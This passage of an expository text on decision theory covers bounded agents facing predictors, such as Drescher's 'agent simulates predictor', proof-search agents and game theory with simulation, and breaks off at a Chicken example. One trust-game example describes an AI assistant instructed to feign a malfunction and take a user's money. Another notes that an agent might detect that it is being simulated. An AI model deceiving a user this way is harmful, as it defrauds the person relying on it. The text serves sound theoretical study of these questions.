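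Brittleness is therefore a serious problem for an agent that counts only exact matches when it meets agents built by others and mutual cooperation is worth only a few times more than mutual defection. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, two such agents might reach the same conclusion 95 per cent of the time, whichever conclusion it was, and still defect and get 1 each instead of about 3. Brittleness matters much less between copies of one program with the same information, or when the stakes are as lopsided as in the original dilemma and even a 1 per cent chance of an exact match justifies cooperating. An agent with spare computing power could also create a match by running the weaker agent's procedure. It would gain from this whenever cooperation was worth more than the accuracy it gave up, but it would first have to find out the weaker agent's procedure.

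## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that computes less than the agent

In the twin dilemma, an agent with spare computing power could benefit from running its weaker twin's procedure. A similar ability costs the agent almost a million dollars in "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher proposed in April 2010. Drescher simplified it from prisoner's dilemmas that Wei Dai and others had been discussing.

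The boxes and payoffs are the same as in the standard problem, but the predictor can't simulate the agent in detail. It knows which decision theory the agent follows and how much the agent can compute, and it predicts the choice by general reasoning from those two facts. The agent can compute far more than the predictor, and it has the predictor's program, which it can run in full before choosing. In Drescher's version, the agent follows updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT that developed from Dai's proposal.

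The agent learns what is in box B by running the predictor's program. It then gives the forecast a probability of 1, whichever choice it supposes itself to make. Both boxes together hold $1,000 more than box B alone, so it takes both. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can follow this short argument, so it leaves box B empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

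A weaker agent that couldn't run the predictor would have to reason about it in general terms. If the agent knew only that the predictor forecasts agents like itself correctly, it would expect $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, so it would take one. The predictor could follow that reasoning and would put the $1,000,000 in the box.

In this scenario, the agent knows the predictor's exact computation budget because it has the predictor's program, and the predictor knows that the agent's budget is large. The predictor's knowledge hurts the agent. If the predictor thought the agent's budget was small, it would put the million in box B, and the agent would discover this, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

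### What each party can prove

In *Example decision theory problem* (2011), Vladimir Slepnev turned the story into a problem about proofs. A formal proof is a string of symbols that follows from given axioms by given rules, so a program can find every proof up to a certain length by checking every string. The maximum length limits how much the program computes.

The agent finds all proofs of up to M symbols and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor finds all proofs of up to N symbols, where N is much smaller than M, and fills or empties box B based on what it has proved about the agent's action. The predictor also has an axiom that the agent lacks, which states that the agent's proof system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction.

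M has to be vastly larger than N. The agent can prove what the predictor will do by writing out the predictor's whole run. If proofs use an alphabet of ten symbols and N is 100, the predictor may have to check 10<sup>100</sup> strings, and a proof that traces all this work is at least that long. M would have to be larger still.

Write A = 1 if the agent takes one box and A = 2 if it takes both, and let U be its payoff. By tracing the predictor's run, the agent proves that box B contains some amount X. It then proves:

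if A = 1, then U = X

if A = 2, then U = X + $1,000

The second payoff is higher, so it takes both boxes. The predictor reaches the same conclusion without knowing X and without running the agent:

1. The agent can search far enough to find out X, so it will prove both of the statements above.
2. Suppose it takes one box anyway. It must then have found another proof, that taking one box pays more than X + $1,000.
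3. If it takes one box, its proof system can also prove that it does, by tracing the agent's own run. (This proof is too long for the agent to find before it chooses, but it exists.)
4. The system would then prove both that the payoff is X and that it is more than X + $1,000, which is a contradiction.
5. By the extra axiom, the agent's system contains no contradictions, so the agent takes both boxes.

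This argument is about as long for a gigantic M as for a moderate one, provided M has a short description. A predictor limited to a little computation can therefore forecast an agent that can use a huge amount.

### Where the agent goes wrong

Every statement the agent proves is true. Box B is empty, so X is 0, and the agent has proved "if A = 1, then U = 0". This statement is true because A is not 1, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. "If A = 1, then U = $1,000,000" is true for the same reason, but the agent doesn't find a proof of it within M symbols. The agent's mistake is to treat the "if" statement it did prove as a description of what would happen if it took one box.

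The predictor foresees the agent's choice, while the agent assumes that the forecast would be the same whatever it chose. One commenter on Slepnev's post thought that this made the problem contradict itself, but the second claim is only the agent's assumption, and the forecast matches the choice the agent actually makes.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent resisted a similar temptation by treating the sight of the full box as an input to its procedure. In Drescher's problem, the agent receives no such input. It works out the contents of the box through its own reasoning, and its model then includes the forecast as a settled fact. If someone gave it a graph with an arrow from its output to the forecast, it would take one box even after running the predictor. Another commenter proposed roughly this, saying that the agent should take one box while fully expecting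 it to be empty. An agent that reliably did so would be wrong to expect an empty box, because the predictor would foresee its choice and fill the box.

However, someone still has to add the arrow from the agent's decision to the prediction. Proof search was attractive partly because the agent could discover what depended on its choice without being given a graph, but in this case it discovers that nothing does. One contributor to these discussions thinks it may be easier to solve such problems directly than to produce a general theory of logical counterfactuals, since anyone can check whether an agent gets the million.

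Commenters also pointed out that Slepnev's model doesn't specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way. The obvious fix is for the predictor to look only for a proof that the agent takes one box, and to leave box B empty if it doesn't find one. Under that rule, the agent loses the million even if the predictor lacks its extra axiom, because the predictor finds no proof and leaves the box empty, and the agent discovers this and takes both boxes. If the predictor filled the box by default, the same agent would get $1,001,000.

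Another complaint about the axiom was that it gives the predictor an unfair advantage in knowledge. The agent can't simply be given the matching axiom, that the predictor's system is consistent. If both systems had such axioms, each could indirectly prove its own consistency, and by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

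### Stronger axioms against a longer search

A later model explores that asymmetry by giving one party stronger axioms and the other a longer proof search, then swapping these advantages. The weaker axioms are those of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers, and the stronger ones are those of ZFC, the set theory mathematicians usually work in. ZFC proves that everything PA proves is true, but PA can't prove this about ZFC.

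In the first arrangement, the agent uses ZFC but searches only proofs of up to N symbols, and the predictor uses PA with no limit. The agent's search is finite, so PA can prove what the agent chooses by tracing the search, and the predictor always finds that proof. The predictor fills box B only if it proves that the agent takes one box. The agent looks first for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then for one that pays $1,000,000, then $1,000 and finally $0. It acts on the first such proof it finds, and takes both boxes if it finds none.

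Because ZFC proves that PA is sound, the agent has a short proof that the predictor forecasts one box exactly when the agent takes one box. Suppose the agent found a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. It would take both, the predictor would have foreseen this, and the payoff would be $1,000, so ZFC would have proved a falsehood. The same argument rules out a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,000,000, and a similar argument rules out a proof that taking one box pays $1,001,000. The first proof the agent can find is therefore that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box and receives that amount.

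In the second arrangement, the predictor uses ZFC with the limit and the agent uses PA without one, so the agent can trace the predictor's search. If box B is full, PA proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, which is the first sum on the agent's list, so the agent takes both. If box B is empty, PA proves that taking both pays $1,000 and does not prove a higher payoff for either action, so the agent still takes both. The predictor finds a short proof in ZFC that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so it leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000.

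In both arrangements, each party has the other's program and so knows the other's limit. In the first, the agent gains from having a limit that the predictor knows, because that limit lets the predictor trace the agent's reasoning. In the second, having no limit costs the agent $999,000.

A search through infinitely many proofs never ends if the proof it is looking for doesn't exist, so the unlimited party needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that immediately determines whether a given program will ever stop. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* follows an idea of Jessica Taylor's and proves the same two results by giving each party an oracle, one more powerful than the other. It also mentions a finite version, in which both parties have limited computation but one limit is much higher. The oracle versions are less realistic but have cleaner proofs.

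In the successful arrangement, an agent that reasons by proofs alone, with no graph, can still take one box for the right reason. This doesn't solve the problem for Drescher's agent, because the predictor in that arrangement computes more than the agent does. More computation wouldn't help an agent in the unsuccessful arrangement. The agent would need to trust the predictor's axioms, which would then have to be weaker.

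One commenter argued that the agent may even be right to take both boxes in the second arrangement, because it can't prove in PA that the predictor's reasoning is consistent. An agent that can't rule out inconsistency has little reason to rely on the prediction. But the commenter still worried that the agent proves that taking one box pays nothing and fails to prove that it pays a million, when an agent that was merely unsure of the predictor should prove neither.

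### Deciding before finding out

The powerful agent would do better if it chose before working out the forecast. A reader asked Slepnev what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than N symbols leaves it with only $1,000. The agent could prove this, but it has no rule for acting on the result. Finding the long proof is harmless unless the agent uses it, but the agent as Slepnev defined it always uses the proof with the highest payoff. Slepnev replied that he would like a decision theory that automatically ignored such proofs when appropriate, and that his didn't.

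In one of the posts collected in LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, Vladimir Nesov suggests that the agent temporarily keep itself from learning the forecast. The predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and forecasts both if it fails. During the first stage of its reasoning, the agent checks whether it can prove that the predictor forecasts one box. If it can, it takes both boxes. A sound predictor forecasts one box only if the agent really takes one, so this rule ensures that the agent finds no such proof during the first stage. Still not knowing the forecast, the agent may then prove that the forecast will match its choice, and take one box for that reason.

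Two readers objected that if the predictor forecasts one box, an agent that checks every proof up to a large enough length must find the proof of this that traces the predictor's run. Nesov answered that the agent stops long before that length, because its first stage is very short compared with what it could do and it decides as soon as it has the conditional proof. He offered this as a possible way forward and didn't prove that the predictor would then forecast one box.

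If Nesov's agent gets the million, it does so by leaving most of its computation budget unused. Fixing a policy before simulating the predictor has the same effect. Abram Demski reports in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that this solves Drescher's problem, though he calls it a "dirty trick" that gives no insight. Either way, the predictor has to be able to tell that the agent will stop early. If the agent could resume its search unnoticed, it would face the original problem again.

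### A predictor that stops after N steps

In the limited predictor problem, the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps, without proving anything about it, and predicts whatever the program outputs. If the program hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty. The agent can read the predictor's program, so it knows N. The predictor doesn't need to know the agent's budget, because it only checks whether the program finishes within N steps.

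A predictor could hardly duplicate the state of a human being, but *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that it could easily duplicate the state of an AI running on an ordinary digital computer, because such computers are designed to allow copying. Its author also finds it strange that many discussions of simulated thought overlook the possibility that whoever is reasoning about the boxes might be the simulation.

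If the predictor simulates the agent for at most N steps, an agent that counts its steps can eventually tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is still thinking after step N, it must be the real agent, because the predictor would have stopped the simulation. But it then also knows that box B is empty, so it may as well take both boxes. To get the million, it has to choose only box B before step N, while it could still be either the real agent or the simulation.

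A program that always takes one box finishes in a step or two and gets the million. It is harder to write a general program that reads a description of its situation and works out what to do within N steps. An agent with a halting oracle can do this easily, because the oracle does the hard computation instantly and the agent's own running time is provably short. If N exceeds that running time, the agent can prove that the forecast will match its choice.

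### Why a random limit defeats plain proof search

Without an oracle, the agent has to search for a proof, and for most values of N it runs out of time. Any proof about what the agent will be paid has to include the program that determines the payment, and therefore N, which is part of the predictor's program. If N is algorithmically random, meaning that it has no description much shorter than its own digits, writing N out in the proof takes about log N symbols. An exhaustive search has to go through all strings of that length, and their number grows exponentially with the length.

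Suppose that N is a patternless number of 30 digits and that proofs use an alphabet of 50 symbols. The predictor stops after fewer than 10<sup>30</sup> steps. Even if a proof could consist of only the digits of N, there would be 50<sup>30</sup>, or about 10<sup>51</sup>, strings of that length to check. For a more realistic proof of 300 symbols, there would be about 10<sup>510</sup>.

A predictor that allows the agent more steps doesn't help. Each extra random digit multiplies the number of steps by ten, but it also makes the proof one symbol longer, which multiplies the number of strings by 50, so the agent falls further behind as N grows.

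If N has a short description, the agent can succeed. Suppose the predictor waits 10<sup>1000</sup> steps, a limit that can be written in a few symbols. If the proof still takes 300 symbols and the agent spends a thousand steps on each string, it finishes in about 10<sup>513</sup> steps, within the limit. So an agent can fail when the limit is a random number and succeed with another limit of similar size, only because the second is easier to write down.

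This difficulty arises only in blind search. The agent can read N in the source code, and a program that copied it as a single unit, instead of trying every possible sequence of digits, would have far fewer strings to search. People don't solve Newcomb's problem by listing all possible arguments in order of length. The result still matters for the theory, because exhaustive search is the method for which Slepnev and others could prove that an agent behaves well.

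### An agent that knows how long it takes

The proposed solution for limits with short descriptions adapts an agent from *A model of UDT without proof limits*. That agent was designed to avoid a problem that affects all agents that choose by searching for proofs. Suppose a program gives the agent 5 if it chooses 1, and 10 if it chooses 2. The agent should choose 2. But suppose it first finds a proof that choosing 2 would give it 0. It then chooses 1, which makes "if the agent chooses 2, it gets 0" true, because the agent doesn't choose 2. Since the statement is true, even a sound system can contain this proof, which people who work on these models call "spurious".

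The agent avoids spurious proofs in three steps:

1. It searches until it has found, for every action, at least one proof of the form "if I take this action, my payoff is such and such".
2. It notes the length L of the longest of these proofs, and then searches all proofs up to a much greater length, such as 10<sup>L</sup>, for one showing that it does *not* take a certain action. If it finds one, it takes that action.
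3. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest proved payoff.

The second step guards against spurious proofs. A sound proof system never triggers it, because the agent would respond by making the proved statement false. Suppose the agent had found a spurious proof that choosing 2 yields 0. The second search would also reach the correct proof that choosing 2 yields 10, and the two together imply that the agent doesn't choose 2. The agent would find this and choose 2, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore can't contain a spurious proof that short. The guard fails if the correct proof is so much longer than a spurious one that the second search doesn't reach it.

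For the limited predictor problem, the agent also needs an estimate of its own running time. This is a function g(L), the number of steps it will have run if its first search ends with proofs of length L. The agent looks for proofs about what it will be paid if it takes a given action *and* finishes within g(L) steps. If N is larger than g(L), it can then prove that the predictor will predict its choice. A program can contain a correct estimate of its own running time the same way it can contain a description of itself, by quining.

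The second search takes a huge amount of computation. If L is 300, the agent has to examine strings of up to 10<sup>300</sup> symbols. With an alphabet of 50, there are around 50 to the power 10<sup>300</sup> of them, and the predictor's time limit has to be even larger than that number. A limit of 10 to the power 10<sup>1000</sup> would be enough and is short to write, but no physical predictor could wait that long. The result therefore establishes that the agent succeeds in principle for some limits, but doesn't provide a program that anyone could run.

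A reader of the post on proof limits asked whether the second search could have length L + 1 instead of 10<sup>L</sup>. The reply was that this should work in practice, and that the longer search mainly makes it easier to prove things about the agent. With the shorter search, the 300-symbol example would again need something like 10<sup>513</sup> steps. But two conflicting proofs about the same action might then have nearly the same length, and the agent would have no good reason to treat the shorter one as the natural one. It is also unclear whether the agent has to mention its running time explicitly, since a proof without such a clause might turn up anyway.

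In this version, the agent knows the predictor's computing budget and does better by deciding within it. A slow agent with a much larger budget doesn't get the million dollars, even if it eventually chooses one box.

### Whether these problems are fair

How much Drescher's problem counts against FDT depends on whether it is fair, since Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage only on problems where the outcome depends on what the agent does and the agent's beliefs are accurate. They report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival theory. CDT and EDT agents with the same computing power would also take both of Drescher's boxes, so they don't beat the updateless agent, but the crude rule "always take one box" beats it by $999,000.

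In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong asks whether Drescher's problem is fair. He accepts that Newcomb's original problem is fair. But in Drescher's problem, the predictor can forecast the agent reliably only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, so the algorithm matters as well as the choice.

Suppose two agents both take one box. The first follows a simple rule, and the second decides after an immense calculation whose result no short argument can predict. A predictor that fills the box only when it has proved that the agent takes one box will pay the first agent $1,000,000 and the second nothing. On the strict reading of fairness, this is unfair, because the two agents did the same thing. But when Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem as fair, they require people to take one box *predictably*. If being predictable counts as part of an agent's behaviour,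 the second agent has behaved differently and has a weaker claim that the result is unfair.

In the limited predictor problem, the payment depends on what the agent chooses and how long it takes to choose, and answering sooner never reduces the payment. Running time is part of the agent's behavior, so a definition of fairness that allowed for time would include this problem. It would also include Newcomb's original problem, which is the special case where time makes no difference.

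A commenter on Slepnev's post would exclude Drescher's problem for a different reason. In his scheme, a decision theory takes a description of the world and produces a strategy, and the world may respond only to that strategy. A predictor that reasons about the agent's decision theory breaks this rule, so under the scheme the problem is badly posed. This rules the difficulty out by definition, but an agent whose source code other people can read will still meet predictors that reason about its decision theory.

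Leong thought that a theory that did well on such problems would probably do badly on others. One respondent disagreed, arguing that the problem captures something about real bargaining and derives from a game in which two players each write down a number. If one theory did well on problems like Drescher's and another did well on everything else, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faced and apply the right theory. This combined procedure would itself be a decision theory that does well on both. This argument is incomplete because the predictor forecasts the combined procedure, including the part that identifies the problem. That part must be simple enough for a weak predictor to follow and must finish before the agent has run the predictor.

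Researchers have had only partial success in making fairness precise. Another respondent had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problem for updateless agents: single-player games drawn as trees, programs with access to a halting oracle, and formulas in a logic of provability. Drescher's problem fits none of them, and the respondent hadn't found any such class for ordinary programs without oracles. Real agents are ordinary programs at best, so the claim that FDT wins on all fair problems has no definite meaning when computation budgets matter.

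The problem looks fairer if it belongs to a long series. Suppose the agent and the predictor have enough computing power in each round to know the results of all earlier rounds, and the predictor forecasts by logical induction. The predictor will then learn the agent's policy from experience, whatever the agent's source code looks like, and an agent that keeps taking one box will come to find that box full. Only the policy matters in the long run, so a formal definition of fairness based on such series can count Drescher's problem as fair. This argument is harder to apply to a single encounter. In a related exchange, one participant asked about the last problem of this kind that an agent expects to face, when it has no future forecasts to influence and is tempted to take both boxes.

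The respondent who brought up bargaining thought that the search for a fair class was irrelevant, and that theorists should look for the best compromise over the problems agents will actually meet. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality is a very similar criterion. If its environments included predictors like Drescher's, the best program for a powerful machine would sometimes use much less computation than the machine could perform. How much less would depend on how often the machine met predictors who knew its budget, compared with problems in which the extra computation helped.

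## Dividing ten dollars with someone who can simulate you

A bargaining game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev closely resembles Drescher's problem. In both, the party that can compute more gets less. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. If they add up to more, neither gets anything. The agent follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the human in full, but the human can't simulate the agent.

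### Why nine is a safe demand

If one player writes n, the other's best reply is 10 − n, because a larger number takes the sum over 10 and a smaller one earns less. The exception is when n is 10, because then no reply earns anything. Any two numbers that add up to 10 therefore form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing only their own number. Two players with equal abilities might well settle on 5 each, but 9 and 1 is also an equilibrium.

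The human doesn't know exactly how the agent's decision theory works, but she has heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that it will foresee whatever she writes and give the best reply, so she can safely write 9. Writing 10 would be risky because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, and so would have no reason to write 0.

The agent in this version searches for proofs, trying the highest payoffs first. Once it has simulated the human, it can prove that she writes 9. Writing 1 then earns the agent $1, the most it can get, so it writes 1.

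Soares and Fallenstein call this result uncomfortable. The human's inability to predict the agent gives her something like the advantage of moving first, even though neither player sees the other's number before writing their own. They find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent, but they don't offer a remedy.

Writing 9 can be her better choice even if she isn't certain that the agent can simulate her. Suppose it can do so with probability q and otherwise writes 5. Writing 9 then earns her $9 × q on average, while writing 5 earns her $5 either way. Writing 9 is better if q is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

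### Refusing the demand

An agent that compared policies could consider refusing low offers by writing 5 whatever the simulation shows, instead of replying to 9 with 1. It would then get nothing from anyone who demands more than 5. Whether this policy is better depends on whether it affects the number the human writes. If she would write 9 however such agents respond, the agent loses a dollar by refusing. If she would have heard that such agents refuse, and therefore written 5, it gains $4.

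Suppose the agent meets many people, of whom a fraction s would learn its policy and write 5 if it refuses, while the rest write 9 regardless. Refusing earns $5 × s on average and giving in earns $1, so the agent should refuse if s is above 20 per cent. It can do better by refusing only some of the time. If it tosses a coin whenever it foresees a 9, and writes 1 on heads and 5 on tails, a person who knows this expects only $4.50 from demanding $9, less than the $5 she would get by writing 5. This deters her, provided the agent treats other unequal demands similarly, and the agent now gets 50 cents on average from people who always write 9. This policy beats giving in if s is above one in nine.

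The proof-searching agent can't follow either policy, because it treats the human's number as settled, just as Drescher's agent did with the forecast. To follow one, it would have to be updateless about the results of its own calculations as well as its observations, and a general rule for that has proved hard to write down.

### Paying to simulate

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, ask more generally when being able to simulate helps the two players. They take any game in which two players choose at the same time and add an option for the first player. She can simulate the second player, which lowers her payoff by c, then learn what he is going to do and give her best reply. The simulation is never wrong, and he either can't tell whether she ran it or can't react if she did.

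Their main example is a matter of trust. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If Bobble has instructed the assistant to cooperate, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, it pretends to malfunction and takes the whole $150,000. Alice can also walk out. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs (Alice's first) are:

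| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice should trust Bobble only if it cooperates at least 80 per cent of the time. But if she trusts it, Bobble earns more by defecting, so in every equilibrium she walks out and both get nothing.

Suppose Bobble shares enough source code for Alice to have a programmer test the assistant for $7,000. In equilibrium, she can't test every time, because Bobble would then always cooperate and the tests would waste money. She also can't always trust without testing. Both players must randomize between their options, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent.

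Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice then expects, in thousands of dollars:

trusting blindly: 25 × (1 − d) − 100 × d

simulating first: 25 × (1 − d) − 7

Alice does equally well by trusting blindly or simulating when $100,000 × d = $7,000, so Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. When Bobble cooperates, it gets $25,000 whether or not Alice simulates it. If it defects, it gets $150,000 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates it. Bobble therefore does equally well by cooperating or defecting if Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates it the other five. On average, Alice then gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

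Repeating the calculation with other costs gives the following results:

| Cost of simulating | How often Alice simulates | How often Bobble defects | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 in 6 | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 5 in 6 | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 5 in 6 | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| more than $20,000 | never | at least 20% | $0 | $0 |

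Alice simulates at the same rate until the cost of simulating passes $20,000, because her rate has to keep Bobble indifferent and Bobble's payoffs don't include that cost. The cost does change how often Bobble defects, so each extra dollar of cost leaves Alice $1.25 worse off. Kovařík and colleagues prove that every such game has a finite number of critical costs, and that between neighboring ones the simulator's strategy in a given equilibrium can stay fixed while the other player's changes linearly with the cost.

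The possibility of simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation. If simulating Bobble costs Alice $7,000, there is still an equilibrium in which she walks out. When she expects Bobble to cooperate at most 28 per cent of the time, simulating costs her more than it gains her on average, and if she is going to walk out, Bobble loses nothing by defecting. This equilibrium disappears only if somebody pays her to simulate, in which case she always does and Bobble always cooperates.

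### Who gains and who loses

Alice and Bobble both gain from simulation because only distrust kept them from cooperating. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one in which both players would do strictly better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the second player could openly commit to an action first. They prove that in such a game, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, an equilibrium with some simulation is strictly better for both players than every equilibrium without it. The theorem also requires that whenever the simulator has several equally good replies, the other player doesn't care which one she picks.

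Kovařík and colleagues point out that Parfit's hitchhiker fits this description. The driver is in Alice's position and the hitchhiker is in Bobble's. Decision theorists usually treat the driver as a fixed part of the problem, who always looks and always responds in the same way, but in the simulation model she decides whether looking is worth the price.

In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. If two players each pick a number and the first wins a dollar if the numbers match, the second doesn't want the first to know his number.

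Simulation can also hurt the player who does it. In another of their examples, the simulator picks a row and the other player picks a column (the simulator's payoff is again first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the column player whichever row the simulator picks, so the simulator picks Down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. But a column player who expects the simulator to predict their choice before moving should pick Right. The simulator then picks Up to get 1 instead of 0, and the column player gets 2. The simulator ends up with one point less because she can simulate the column player, even though using this ability is optional and carries no direct penalty.

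The human who writes 9 expects the agent to simulate her and write 1. If somebody paid the agent to simulate, it would always do so, and she could count on at least $9. But if simulation is free or costs something, the even split is also an equilibrium. An agent that is sure the human will write 5 has nothing to learn by simulating her, and she has no reason to write 9 if she expects the agent to write 5. So the ability to simulate harms the agent only if the human expects it to simulate her and give in.

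Simulation can hurt both players when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two partners can found a company that would earn each of them 100. The second partner keeps his share in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means jail, so without simulation the first partner doesn't try to guess it and the company goes ahead. If she can simulate his choice of password at little cost, she will steal the money. He foresees this and declines to join, so neither earns the 100. Kovařík and colleagues also construct a game that is unfair to one player if the simulator never simulates and to the other if she always does, so both can profit only if simulation has a moderate cost.

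Working out whether simulation would help in a given game can itself take too much computation. The question is co-NP-hard in general, so no known method answers it efficiently for all large games. It is much easier if simulation is cheap and the payoffs contain no coincidences such as exact ties, because an algorithm can then find all the equilibria in time proportional to the number of entries in the payoff table.

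The model also assumes that the simulator always gives her best reply to what she learns. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their results, since it rules out threats that would leave her worse off if she carried them out. In the number-writing game, the assumption decides the outcome in the human's favour, because an agent that sometimes answered 9 with 5 would violate it. In practice, the simulated party might also hand over fake code, change the code afterwards, or work out that it is inside a simulation.

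### When the simulator learns only the odds

Alice's programmer finds out exactly what the assistant will do, even if Bobble chose its instructions by rolling a die. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) instead considers players who can randomise unpredictably. A simulation then reveals only how likely the assistant is to cooperate.

This change is enough to undo the cooperation between Alice and Bobble. Suppose the test shows that the assistant cooperates with probability 81 per cent. Trusting it is worth $1,250 to Alice on average, so she trusts it, and Bobble earns $48,750, nearly twice as much as it would by always cooperating. But the test costs $7,000, far more than Alice's expected gain. For the test to pay for itself, the assistant would have to cooperate at least 85.6 per cent of the time. Bobble has no reason to cooperate that often,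 because once Alice has run the test, she will trust any assistant that cooperates more than 80 per cent of the time. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't pay for the test, and she walks out.

The 2024 paper also examines a version of the trust game in which Alice can trust Bobble partially. It takes the cost of simulation as given, but points out that someone who wants to be trusted might make his robot easier to understand or help pay for the simulation.

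Randomizing doesn't help the human in the number-writing game. If she tosses a coin to choose between 5 and 9, and the agent learns only the odds, it earns $2.50 on average by writing 5 and $1 by writing 1. It therefore writes 5, and she gets $2.50 on average instead of the $9 she would get by always writing 9. She profits only if the agent can be nearly certain of what she will write, unlike Bobble, who profits from being slightly unpredictable.

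### Computing as a move in bargaining

In these games, a player either simulates the other or doesn't. Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, had already treated every step of computation as a move. They consider two delivery companies that each plan routes for their own vehicles. The companies could save mileage by pooling their deliveries, but finding the best routes is intractable for either company alone and for the two together. Each company has a program that always has a workable plan and improves it the longer it runs.

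Both companies compute until a deadline, without communicating. At each step, a company can work on its own plan, the other company's plan or the joint plan. After the deadline, one company makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which states how much the other would receive if they pooled their deliveries. If the other refuses, each company carries out the best plan it has found for itself, and the value of that plan is its fallback. Both companies know how quickly the programs tend to improve each kind of plan.

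Suppose first that the improvement is entirely predictable, and that both companies know the deadline and which of them will make the offer. The company that receives the offer should spend all its time on its own plan, whatever the other does, and accept any offer that at least matches its fallback. The proposer should spend all its time on either the joint plan or its own.

For example, suppose that by the deadline the proposer could produce a plan for itself worth 10 or a joint plan worth 25, and that the receiver will have a plan of its own worth 8. The proposer works on the joint plan, offers 8 and keeps 17. The receiver accepts and never uses its own plan, so its computation served only to raise the offer. If a faster computer had given the receiver a fallback worth 12, the proposer would have had to offer 12 and keep 13. More computing power therefore helps the receiver, even though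 the proposer knows exactly how much it has. The proposer still benefits from knowing this, because it can offer exactly the value of the receiver's fallback.

When improvement is uncertain, the proposer may want to spend some time on the other company's problem to estimate what the other has found. Suppose the receiver's fallback is equally likely to be 8 or 14, the joint plan is still worth 25, and the proposer's own neglected plan is worth 4. An offer of 14 is sure to succeed and leaves the proposer with 11. An offer of 8 succeeds half the time and leaves it with 10.5 on average. If the proposer knew the fallback, it could offer exactly that amount and keep 14 on average. Simulating the receiver takes computing time away from the joint plan, so the proposer should do it if this lowers the plan's value by less than 3.

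If neither company knows in advance which of them will make the offer, some cases have no equilibrium without randomisation. Larson and Sandholm construct such a case with only two steps of computation. Each company has to choose at random between spending both steps on the joint plan and spending one of them on its own plan. If either company's choice were predictable, one of the two would want to change its choice.

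They also give a reason to be wary of approximations in games. An agent acting alone can often get by with a rough rule for when to stop thinking. In a game, an agent whose rule is only close to the best has a motive to use another strategy, and the outcome may then be far from the intended one. Yet their own method for the uncertain case takes a great deal of computation. If every kind of plan can improve in two ways at each step, the bound they prove for a deadline of ten steps is on the order of 8<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, operations. The model counts the computation companies use to find routes, but not what they use to decide which routes to compute. As in Russell and Subramanian's theory, someone not bound by the time limit has to do that work.

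### What an opponent needs to know

The human who writes 9 knows that the agent's computation budget is large enough to simulate her, but not its exact size or when the agent will stop. Her belief about what the agent does with the simulation's result matters just as much. If more than four in nine such agents refused unequal demands, she would do better to write 5, however powerful they were.

The proposer in Larson and Sandholm's model needs more exact information about the other company's computing budget. If it thinks the other company had ten steps when it had twelve, its offer may fall just short of that company's fallback. The other company then refuses, and both lose what they would have saved by pooling.

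Bobble needs to know only how often Alice skips the test, not how fast her programmer works. If she tested half the time and otherwise trusted blindly, Bobble would earn $75,000 on average by always defecting. Testing at the right frequency protects her only if Bobble can't tell which tests she will skip. If she had many such dealings and skipped every sixth test, Bobble would cooperate five times and defect on the sixth. The agent that always read the first 1,000 records in the blackmailer's archive had the same weakness.

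A thief needs the password itself, and knowing that its owner spent ten seconds choosing it doesn't help her. The owner can protect himself by choosing it at random in a way that she can't reproduce. Hiding its number in this way wouldn't protect the agent from a demand for $9, because the human never has to observe that number. To deter the human, the agent would have to make sure she knew that it often refuses before she wrote anything down.

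## Chicken: deciding when to stop thinking

The human who demands $9 can't simulate the agent, so she never has to decide how closely to study it. When both parties can reason about each other, each has to decide how long to think before it fixes its choice. The game of Chicken shows why this is hard. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight (the agent's payoff comes first):

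| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

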